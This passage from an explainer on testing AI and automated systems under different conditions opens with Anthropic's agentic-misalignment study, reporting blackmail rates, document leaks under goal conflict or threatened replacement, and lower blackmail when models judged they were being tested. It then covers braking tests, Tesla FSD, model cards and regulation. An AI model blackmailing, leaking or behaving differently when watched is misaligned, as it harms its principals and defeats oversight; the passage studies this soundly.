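Tests of agents may measure unwanted actions instead of wrong answers. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. The researchers varied whether the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans, and whether the company intended to replace the agent. They counted how often the agent blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents.

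When models faced both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models also used blackmail when they faced replacement without a goal conflict. Some leaked documents when they had a goal conflict but faced no threat, and leaks were rare when neither condition was present.

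The main results don't give all four combinations of threat and goal conflict for the same harmful act. For blackmail, they report the case with only a threat, and for leaking, they report the cases with only a goal conflict and with neither condition. The comparison shows that either condition alone can produce harmful conduct, but not whether the two interact, because the story and the opportunity for harm also changed.

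The rates are also specific to the stories tested. For 96 cases of blackmail in 100 runs, the 95% interval is 90% to 98%, but it applies only to further runs of the same story. In Matteucci and Neumann's terms, the researchers held the story constant, while a claim about agents in general would need many stories drawn at random. The researchers also wrote the scenarios to leave the agent few other ways to protect its goal or avoid replacement, and real agents may usually have more options.

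Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that staged tests could understate how often a model would behave this way in real use. But the researchers didn't assign those conclusions at random, so something else in a run, such as how closely the model examined the emails, could have affected both what it concluded and whether it blackmailed the executive.

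To turn the rates into a risk for a deployed agent, a company would also need to know how often the agent faces a comparable conflict or threat and has an opportunity to do harm, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. If such a situation arose in one of every 100,000 sessions and the 96% rate held, the agent would attempt blackmail about once in 104,000 sessions, but both the frequency of the situation and the 96% rate are guesses about real use.

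## Track tests and records from deployed systems

Recorded data, experiments and simulators can show that a condition raises a model's error. To find out whether deployed systems also fail in that condition, testers have to compare those results with records made after release. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians allows an unusually direct comparison. These systems use cameras, radar or both to detect a person in a car's path, warn the driver, and brake if a collision is close. Several organisations have tested them on tracks by day and night, and one has also analysed crash records by light level.

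### Pedestrian braking by light and clothing

The American Automobile Association's (AAA's) *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reports tests in which four new cars drove towards dummies on a closed track. By day, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs at 20 mph. At 30 mph, only one car avoided it, in two of its five runs. At night, the braking systems were ineffective. AAA ran the night test at 25 mph, a speed it hadn't used by day, so the difference between the day and night results reflects speed as well as darkness.

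AAA ran every test in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) at 25 mph, using newer versions of the same four models. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a road worker's fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
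|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All cars (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

The 2019 versions had hit the dummy in all 16 of their night runs, so the systems have improved. Overall, they still did worse at night than in daylight, though the Camry and the Model 3 did not.

High-visibility clothing made almost no difference at night on average across the four cars. But the Accord warned its driver in three of five night runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility ones, while the Malibu did better with high-visibility clothes. Five runs are too few to establish either change. If clothing had no effect on the Accord, a split as uneven as three warnings to none would still happen about one time in six.

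The Model 3's daytime result depends on how AAA simulated a driver's reaction. When a warning sounded, the test driver took his foot off the accelerator within half a second and did nothing else. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the car never applied its emergency brakes by day and slowed only because electric cars brake gently when the driver releases the accelerator. In three of the five runs it came within 14 to 22 cm of the dummy without touching it, and in the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. AAA describes this gentle braking as sufficient to avoid impact, but it wasn't in those two runs. The test doesn't show what the car would have done if the driver hadn't reacted.

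The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, had already found a problem with reflective clothing. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small 2023 SUVs at 25 mph in the dark. They varied the lighting at the crossing (none, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that the US highway agency recommends) and dressed the dummy in four ways. Using low-beam headlights, they ran every combination up to three times with the dummy crossing from each side. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction, as a percentage, for two of the cars.

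| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on black | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one.

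The effect of lighting depended strongly on clothing. The reflective jacket raised the CX-5's speed reduction from 30% to 53% on an unlit road but lowered it from 84% to 62% at 20 lux. Brighter crossings made no difference to either car when the pedestrian wore reflective strips. A tester who varied the lighting only with a dummy in black would have missed this and concluded that brighter crossings solve much of the problem. Each figure averages at most six runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

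Which car looks worse also depends on the measure. The CX-5 hit the dummy in 88% of its runs and the CR-V did so in 84%, but the CX-5 reduced its speed by 41% on average and the CR-V by only 22%. Neither collision rate predicts the rate on the road, because Kidd and Spivey gave every kind of clothing equal weight and stopped testing a condition early once the result seemed clear.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that reflective strips may break up the human outline that the systems are meant to detect. They tested the strips on black clothes rather than the fluorescent ones road workers wear, and left open whether real workwear would cause the same failure. AAA's later test used real workwear, and the Accord, another Honda, failed in all five night runs. Together, the two tests are stronger evidence against Honda's systems than either is alone, but they don't show that reflective clothing makes such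 systems fail in general. The CR-V had earned the second-highest grade in IIHS's own night rating, which used a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers.

*Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of day and night, covering 5,894 IIHS runs with 212 vehicles. On average, the systems responded later and reduced speed less at night with low beams than by day or at night with high beams. The analysis probably understates the effect of darkness, because it left out runs in which the car never braked automatically.

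### Crash records by light level

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without pedestrian braking, using models on which it was optional. In data from nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of 2017 to 2020 models, cars with the system had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that the records for about 650 of these crashes included details such as lighting and speed limit. Pedestrian braking reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

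Nobody recorded how many miles each car drove in the dark, so quasi-induced exposure, one of Cicchino's two methods, counts crashes of a kind that the system can't affect as a stand-in for miles driven. Being hit from behind could be one such crash. These invented counts show the calculation.

| Condition | System | Pedestrian crashes | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | With | 68 | 2,000 | 0.034 |
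| Daylight | Without | 100 | 2,000 | 0.050 |
| Dark, unlit | With | 30 | 500 | 0.060 |
| Dark, unlit | Without | 36 | 600 | 0.060 |

By day, the ratio is 32% lower with the system than without it (0.034/0.050 = 0.68). On unlit roads, the two ratios are equal. The method assumes that the number of cars hit from behind reflects how much each group drives in each condition. It gives the relative effect of the system in each condition, but not the number of crashes per mile.

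A finding of no effect is weak when it rests on small counts. In the invented example, the 95% interval for unlit roads runs from a 39% reduction to a 65% increase, so it includes an effect as large as the one in daylight. Cicchino cautiously reports that she found no evidence that the system was effective on unlit roads. Her result is more convincing because AAA's track test, which has quite different weaknesses from her study, also found that cars from the same period failed in the dark.

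The two kinds of evidence also agree about turning. None of AAA's cars in 2019 avoided, or even slowed for, an adult just after a right turn, and Cicchino found no benefit when the car was turning. The evidence is less consistent about speed. Track results were much worse at 30 mph than at 20 mph, but Cicchino found about the same reduction in crashes on roads with limits of 30 to 35 mph (34%) as on slower roads (32%). The reduction disappeared only at limits of 50 mph or more. The difference may arise partly because real drivers often brake too, which AAA's test drivers did not, and because cars don't always reach pedestrians at the speed limit. Cicchino's analysis didn't break crashes down by clothing, so it can't confirm the track results on reflective strips.

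IIHS also tested eight small SUVs in darkness. Most did worse than by day, and their headlight ratings didn't predict how much worse. A Toyota with poorly rated headlights beat all the others on low beams, while the two worst cars had well-rated headlights. A Volkswagen that used only radar performed the same in darkness and daylight but was the worst car by day, so a small gap between day and night doesn't show that a system performs well.

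The best cars in those tests were too new to appear in the crash study. Crash records take years to accumulate, and by then manufacturers may have changed the system. In its first official night ratings (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*), IIHS gave the 2022 Camry its top grade, which is consistent with the Camry's perfect score in AAA's 2025 test. Cicchino's finding about unlit roads may no longer hold for such cars.

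### How much the tester can change the result

In AAA's 2025 test, a robotic platform moved the dummy, and the team repeated any run in which the dummy strayed more than 10 cm from its path. People who set up each trial by hand can change the result considerably. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a service that tests learned models on real robot arms, with tasks such as opening a drawer. In their experience, the measured success rate for the same model, task and props can change from 0% to 100% between tests.

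Yakefu and colleagues compared three kinds of tester on two robot tasks. Experienced testers had recorded the demonstrations used to train the models, and tried to arrange the objects as they had then. Newcomers had only read the instructions. The third group had developed the models and wanted them to do well. The developers measured higher success rates than the others, and the newcomers' results were the least stable. A plot of where one developer had placed a box showed that he had worked out where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the box there.

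Their remedy is to lay a reference photograph over the live camera picture so that the tester can move the objects until the two match. This gave steadier results than experienced testers did. For comparing models, they propose that the tester arrange the scene before a computer picks a model at random, without telling the tester which one. The tester's bias may still raise or lower all the scores, but it can't favour one model.

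The reference photographs come from the same demonstrations as the training data, so the results may not hold for objects placed elsewhere. Yakefu and colleagues also let the room's lighting vary because they believe the models cope with such changes. Their evidence is that a model's output barely changed when they altered an image from one typical run, which is very little support for leaving lighting out of the test conditions.

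Tighter control makes a test easier to repeat but less like real use. In AAA's tests, cars drove on straight, dry, flat asphalt towards a single adult dummy. The US military handles this trade-off by running closely controlled developmental tests first and then, as US law requires, operational tests with typical military users under realistic combat conditions. Those users' mistakes count as part of the result. Testers can't repeat an operational run exactly, so it is harder to tell why one went badly. DOT&E asks for designed experiments, which keep some control even at this stage.

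### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, and added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. On 17 October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after four crashes in reduced visibility with FSD engaged. According to the CarComplaints.com report *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in one of the crashes, and the other three involved Model 3s.

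By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and another that injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

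Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened. The next day, 28 June 2024, it began work on an update to the warning software. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When the first phase closed, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla claimed in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the effect of glare.

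On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. In the document opening this phase, NHTSA raises concerns about the warning software both before and after the update. It will examine whether the software gives drivers enough time to respond and look at six more recent crashes that may be related.

The investigation was still open in July 2026. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the US site Electrek, describes 24 requests for information that NHTSA sent on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned FSD's visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either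 closes a case or seeks a recall.

### Why nine crashes give no rate

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD can fail to warn drivers in glare, fog or dust. They don't show how often it fails, or whether it crashes more often in fog than in clear weather. Suppose another maker knows of nine crashes in fog with its system switched on, and 400 in clear weather over a billion miles, or 0.4 per million miles. It can't tell whether the crash rate is higher in fog unless it knows how far the cars drove in fog.

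| Miles in fog with the system on | Crashes per million miles | Compared with clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 | 22.5 times as high |
| 22.5 million | 0.4 | The same |
| 100 million | 0.09 | Less than a quarter |

Even if the maker knew the miles exactly, chance alone would leave a wide range for the crash rate, since the 95% interval for a count of nine runs from about 4 to 17. To judge whether the system is worse than a person, the maker would also need the crash rate of people driving in fog without the system, because fog makes driving harder for them too.

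The count may also be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. If the invented maker's records included only a third of its fog crashes, the true number would be 27, not nine, and every rate in the table would triple. The records also omit errors that drivers corrected in time. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, nine crashes would represent 900 failures.

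Crash reports also can't show how reliable a warning is. Suppose the cameras' view becomes dangerously poor 1,000 times. The system warns the driver in time 950 times, and each of those drivers takes over safely. Nine of the other 50 cases end in a crash. None of the nine crash reports will contain a timely warning, although the software worked 95% of the time. Software that worked only 5% of the time could produce the same nine reports if a larger share of the unwarned drivers noticed the poor visibility themselves.

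A system's record also depends on when drivers switch it on. Suppose the crash rate with the system on is 0.2 per million miles in light fog and 5 in dense fog. If drivers nearly always switch it off in dense fog, so that only 1% of its fog miles are in dense fog, its overall crash rate in fog will be about 0.25 per million miles. If they come to trust the system and leave it on in all fog, and 30% of those miles are in dense fog, the rate will rise to 1.64 without any change in the software. Pedestrian braking is less affected because it normally runs on every trip.

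A maker could log visibility whenever its system is on. But if the log relied on the same software that fails to detect fog, it would record many foggy miles as clear. Weather-station records would give an independent, though coarser, measure.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Exposure is easier to measure when every use leaves a record. Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. In laboratory tests it had been about as accurate as specialists. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues published a study of its use in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses took the photographs. During the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor in quality to grade.

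Poor lighting was one important cause. Pupils stay small in a bright room, which makes it hard to photograph the retina clearly, and only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. The researchers learned this by watching and interviewing the nurses, so the study can't show how many of the 393 images would have been usable if taken in a dark room.

An accuracy figure that covers only graded images leaves these refusals out. If the system graded 79% of images and graded 90% of those correctly, it would give a correct result for 71% of all images. Refusing a poor image is safer than guessing, but the clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, which meant another journey. Nurses said that they could read some of the refused images themselves.

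Later studies measured accuracy under ordinary clinic conditions. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported that Google's system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases among 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven other retinopathy systems on more than 300,000 images from about 24,000 US veterans, and the systems detected between 51% and 86% of cases. All seven graded the same images, so differences between clinics can't explain that range. A clinic could measure the effect of its own lighting by photographing a few dozen patients with the lights on and again with them off, in random order, and counting the images the system rejects in each condition.

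## What developers tell users about conditions, and what rules require

A clinic can dim its lights if it learns they are too bright for the model, but most users can't run the tests that would reveal this, so they depend on what the developer tells them or builds into the system. A developer that has found a high-risk operating condition can describe it in writing, warn users when it arises, have the model withhold its output, or prevent the system from switching on outside its operational design domain (ODD).

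### Who has to notice the condition

| Measure | Who has to notice the condition | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | The user | A user who has read it and knows what to do |
| Warning at the time | The system | Enough time for the user to respond |
| Withheld output | The system | A person or a safe default to take over the decision |
| Refusal to switch on | The system, before it starts | A safe response if the condition arises later |

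Every measure except the written statement needs a second detector to recognize the condition, and that detector also makes mistakes. Suppose the delivery vans meet dense fog on 1% of trips. Their fog sensor detects it on 95% of those trips, but also raises an alarm on 2% of the other trips. In 10,000 trips, drivers get 95 correct warnings, 198 false ones, and no warning on five foggy trips. NHTSA reported missed warnings of this kind in Tesla's driving software.

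Withholding an output works well when someone else can make the decision. The company's refund agent can pass a claim to staff, who settle it the next day. The van needs its pedestrian detector's output immediately, and if the detector reports nothing, the van's computer may treat the road as empty. The detector has to send an explicit signal that it can't see, so that the van slows down or the driver takes over.

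Preventing a system from switching on is the strictest measure, but whether it makes people safer depends on what replaces the system. A driverless van that stays parked in fog can't hit anyone. But when the detector only backs up a human driver, switching it off can do harm, because a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in fog may still catch most of those the driver overlooks. It would be better to leave it on and warn the driver not to rely on it.

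Some weaknesses don't suit any of these measures. In the IIHS tests, the Honda CR-V didn't slow down for a pedestrian in reflective strips under any lighting. A warning about reflective strips wouldn't help, because a driver who can see the strips has already seen the pedestrian. Until Honda fixes this, it can only tell drivers not to rely on the system at night, whatever pedestrians are wearing.

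### Model cards

The best-known format for a written statement is the model card, a one- to two-page document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine sections, including one on factors, which covers groups of people, the instruments that record the input (such as a camera and its lens), and the environment (such as lighting or humidity).

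In a model card, the developer lists the relevant factors, which could plausibly change the model's error, and the evaluation factors, for which the card gives results. If the two lists differ, the developer explains why. A later section gives the error for each evaluation factor and for combinations of them, with confidence intervals where possible. Readers can compare the two lists to see which foreseeable conditions the developer didn't test.

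Mitchell and colleagues wrote an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists lighting, humidity, camera type and skin type among the relevant factors, but it gives results only by age and gender, because no public collection of smiling faces had labels for the others. A buyer who plans to use the model in dim rooms learns that lighting may matter, but not how much.

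The other example, a detector of toxic comments, shows why a model card has to name the version. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version treated such words much more evenly, so a card for either version would mislead users of the other.

Model cards are harder to write for general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance predates these models, and that developers now need to separate evidence about a model from properties of the service around it. The refund agent's error rate, for example, depends on the delivery company's instructions and databases, which the language model's developer has never seen.

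### What published documents contain

Published model cards usually contain much less than Mitchell and colleagues proposed. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. The share with results by condition is probably even smaller, since an evaluation section may contain only an average. The analysis gives every card equal weight, including those for models that hardly anyone uses.

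Later work hasn't replaced that count. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) relies on it for the claim that cards neglect limitations and evaluation. The paper also cites research that found a gap between the performance developers claimed and what others measured in independent use. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined only ten cards, five from 22 that earlier studies had praised and five from the 30 most popular models on Hugging Face in early 2025. That sample is too small and selective to estimate a share.

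In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reported that only 17 of 130 AI medical devices had public evidence that the maker considered performance by demographic group. In 2025 John Lin and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 such devices and found that about 95% gave no demographic information about the patients. Makers may have given the regulator results that the summaries omit, so both counts measure public disclosure rather than testing.

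Better forms may help developers document their models more fully. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between the model card proposal and actual cards, and describes a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in missing sections while they develop a model. But a complete card can still report a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a measure of how completely developers report evaluations, warns that a high score shows adequate documentation but doesn't show that the evaluation was rigorous. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and also recommend outside audits.

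### What the rules require

In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act will make written statements compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the developer, has to supply instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to include:

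- the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it
- any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether in intended use or under "reasonably foreseeable misuse"
- when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people, and specifications for the input data
- the measures for human oversight.

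The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the act, kept this wording but delayed its application. *Article 13*, an annotated copy of the provision, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, so Article 13 wouldn't apply directly to the vans' pedestrian detector.

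Article 13 requires a provider to name the circumstances that affect accuracy, but not to give an error rate for each. A statement such as "Accuracy may be lower in poor light" might be enough, although the instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The duty covers only known and foreseeable circumstances, so a provider that never looked for conditions where its system performs poorly may have less to disclose. Other parts of the act limit this by requiring providers to test their systems and manage foreseeable risks.

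The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more detailed in its recommendations for medical devices in the United States. It says labelling should give performance by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment, with a confidence interval for every estimate. Labelling should also describe all known limitations, including some too mild to need a formal warning. For example, if a model was trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor would want to know this when the model suggests that diagnosis. The FDA also suggests on-screen information and alerts so that users learn of a risk at the right time.

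These recommendations were still a draft in October 2026, and even the final version won't be binding, though existing regulations already require adequate directions for use. The FDA had placed the final version on a lower-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but has since made it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

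The table compares what the two sets of rules and the model card proposal ask for.

| Information | EU Article 13 | FDA draft | Model card proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error by condition | For groups of people, when appropriate | By patient group, site and equipment | For each evaluation factor and combination |
| Confidence interval | Not mentioned | For every estimate | Where possible |
| Number of test cases | Not mentioned | Yes | Not specified |
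| Untested conditions | Not mentioned | Only as a known limitation | Relevant factors without results, with a reason |
| What the user should do | Human oversight measures | Directions for use | Recommendations |

The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 21448 (2022). It covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see into a low sun. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that makes the system react in a way that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Low sun is a triggering condition for a car whose camera it dazzles, but perhaps not if the car also has radar.

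The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer didn't intend but could have predicted. Misuse can trigger a hazard, such as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a town. It can also remove a safeguard, such as when a driver stops watching the road and can't take over in time. Deliberate tampering is outside the standard's scope.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They can improve the system, restrict where it works, hand control to the driver, or make misuse harder through warnings and driver monitoring. Each manufacturer sets and justifies its own limit on the remaining risk. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

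### Turning high-error slices into rules

A search algorithm such as FreaAI can return thousands of overlapping slices, far too many for a manual. Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, combine the most useful slices into one rule for when not to accept a model's prediction. Their most successful version works like this:

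1. The tester runs FreaAI on labelled cases that the model didn't train on.
2. The tester sets a budget, which is the largest share of cases the rule may select, such as 10%.
3. The algorithm adds the slice that brings in the most new errors for each new correct prediction.
4. It keeps adding slices until the next one would exceed the budget.
5. When a new case falls in any chosen slice, the system sends it to a person, uses a fixed default answer or discards the case.

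In Ackerman and colleagues' example, a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. With a budget of 5%, the rule selects 37 cases containing 13 of the errors, and the error rate among the remaining cases falls from 5% to 3.8%. With a budget of 10%, it selects 99 cases containing 21 errors, and the rate falls to 3.2%. Errors make up about one in three of the first 37 cases but only about one in eight of the next 62.

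Costs determine whether those extra cases are worth checking. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 claims a month and gets 500 wrong. A wrong decision costs the company €50 on average, and a staff review costs €6. Staff decide 2% of claims wrongly. The company considers sending three slices of claims to staff, one after another, and counts each claim only in the first slice that contains it.

| Slice sent to staff | Claims | Agent's errors | Error rate in slice | Error rate in claims left to agent | Monthly saving |
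|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 5.0% | – |
| Long conversations in Polish | 300 | 120 | 40% | 3.9% | €3,900 |
| Claims for several parcels | 500 | 100 | 20% | 3.0% | €1,500 |
| Other long conversations | 1,200 | 96 | 8% | 2.3% | −€3,600 |

For the first slice, staff would make 6 errors instead of the agent's 120. Avoiding 114 errors saves €5,700 and the reviews cost €1,800, which leaves €3,900. Reviews pay for themselves when

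agent's error rate in the slice > staff's error rate + cost of a review / cost of an error

which here is 2% + 6/50 = 14%. The company should therefore send the first two slices to staff and leave the third to the agent. If it also had a limit of 2.5% on the agent's error rate, it would have to send all three and accept the extra cost.

The evidence for the method is mixed. Ackerman and colleagues tested it on four datasets, including census records and credit card defaults, against simpler rules such as withholding low-confidence predictions. Rules built from slices got the best overall score on three of the four. However, 60% of that score came from how well a rule caught errors in the data the algorithm had used to build it. On new data, the slice rules lost much of their advantage, which the researchers attribute to possible overfitting. They didn't test what happens after a person receives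 the selected cases.

Overfitting could lead the company to adopt a rule that loses money. If the agent's true error rate on claims for several parcels were 12% instead of 20%, sending those claims to staff would lose €500 a month instead of saving €1,500. The company should measure each slice's error rate on new claims before adopting the rule. An advantage of slice rules over a confidence threshold is that the company can describe them in words, so staff know why a claim has reached them and what to check.

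### A sample condition statement

The maker of an invented braking system might write this for its customers:

> Do not rely on automatic braking for pedestrians on wet roads after dark. In track tests on wet, unlit roads at night, the system failed to detect 63 of 300 adult dummies (21%; 95% interval 17% to 26%). On dry roads by day, it failed to detect 3 of 300 (1%; interval 0.3% to 2.9%). We ran all tests at 40 km/h with software version 4.2. We have not tested the system with children or people in reflective clothing, in snow or fog, or at higher speeds, and you should not rely on it in those cases either. The van will not warn you that the road is wet, so if it is dark and the road looks wet, drive slowly enough to stop within the distance your headlights show, and brake for pedestrians yourself.

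The counts let a buyer compare the results with its own limit. If the delivery company permits a miss rate of 2.5%, the system clearly fails on wet nights, but it hasn't been shown to pass on dry days either, because the interval for dry days reaches 2.9%. Without the list of untested conditions, a reader who saw no fog problems in the statement might assume the system works in fog.

A driver needs much less information than the company. The first sentence and the last two would fit on a card in the cab, while the numbers help the manager who plans routes. The instruction also refers to something a driver can see rather than a measurement such as the depth of water on the road.

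### Whether statements shift responsibility to users

A maker can also use such a statement to protect itself. If a driver hits someone on a wet night, the maker can point to the manual, and it may feel less pressure to fix the detector. The driver may have had little choice about driving in those conditions, since a courier, for example, can't stop work whenever it rains.

The FDA raised similar doubts about disclaimers in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a device's output any less directive. It also acknowledges that some users may be unable to recognise a wrong output and may be harmed by relying on it.

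The EU's AI Act limits how far providers of high-risk systems can rely on instructions to manage risk. Article 9 requires them to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to control the risks they can't remove. Providing the information required by Article 13 doesn't replace either duty.

On the other hand, only someone present can judge some conditions. A doctor may see signs of a rare form of disease that the device cannot record. A claims clerk may know that a customer's message refers to an earlier phone call. If the developer left the model's weakness in such conditions out of the instructions to avoid burdening these people, the model would be no safer and they would have less reason to check it.

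The objection partly applies to the wet-road statement. The van's computer can detect when the wipers and headlights are on, so it could warn the driver or limit the speed when it rains at night. If the maker left that case to the manual, drivers would have to do a job the van could do. But the road stays wet after the rain stops and the wipers are off, and then only the driver can see it. If neither the van nor the driver could recognise a wet road, the company would have to treat every night trip as if the road were wet.

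## Experiments on whether people act on what they are told about model failures

A driver who has read the statement about wet roads may still rely on the braking system on a wet night. Another may conclude that the system is bad and switch it off in dry daylight, when it works well. These mistakes are usually called misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting it when it would help), terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

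### When a user should rely on a model

A user should rely on a model in a given condition only if the expected loss is lower than with the alternative, such as doing the task by hand:

*e* × *L* + *k* < *a* × *L* + *c*

Here *e* is the model's error rate in that condition, *a* is the error rate of the alternative, *L* is the cost of an error, *k* is the cost of checking that the condition holds, and *c* is the cost of the alternative. The earlier rule for sending refund claims to staff is the case where *k* is zero.

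Suppose a depot clerk handles parcels with torn barcodes, and a model can read the address from a photograph. A misrouted parcel costs €10. Checking whether a label is smudged costs €0.05 in the clerk's time, and reading and typing the address costs €0.20.

| Label | Share of parcels | Model's error | Clerk's error | Loss if she relies on the model | Loss if she reads it herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
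| Clean | 80% | 1% | 3% | €0.15 | €0.50 |
| Smudged | 20% | 36% | 15% | €3.65 | €1.70 |

The clerk should rely on the model for clean labels and read the smudged ones herself. But if the manual gives only the model's average error rate, 8%, she will estimate that relying on it loses €0.85 per label, whether clean or smudged. Reading a label herself costs €0.50 if it is clean and €1.70 if it is smudged, so she will read the clean labels herself (disuse) and leave the smudged ones to the model (misuse). These choices would cost €113 per 100 parcels, compared with €46 under the correct rule. She would do better to use the model for every parcel (€85) or for none (€74).

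### Which patterns of error people learn from experience

Users who aren't told where a model fails may still work it out. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each version of the experiment had 25 workers, who decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept an AI's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only when the AI had a better than 80% chance of being right. Workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn when the AI failed.

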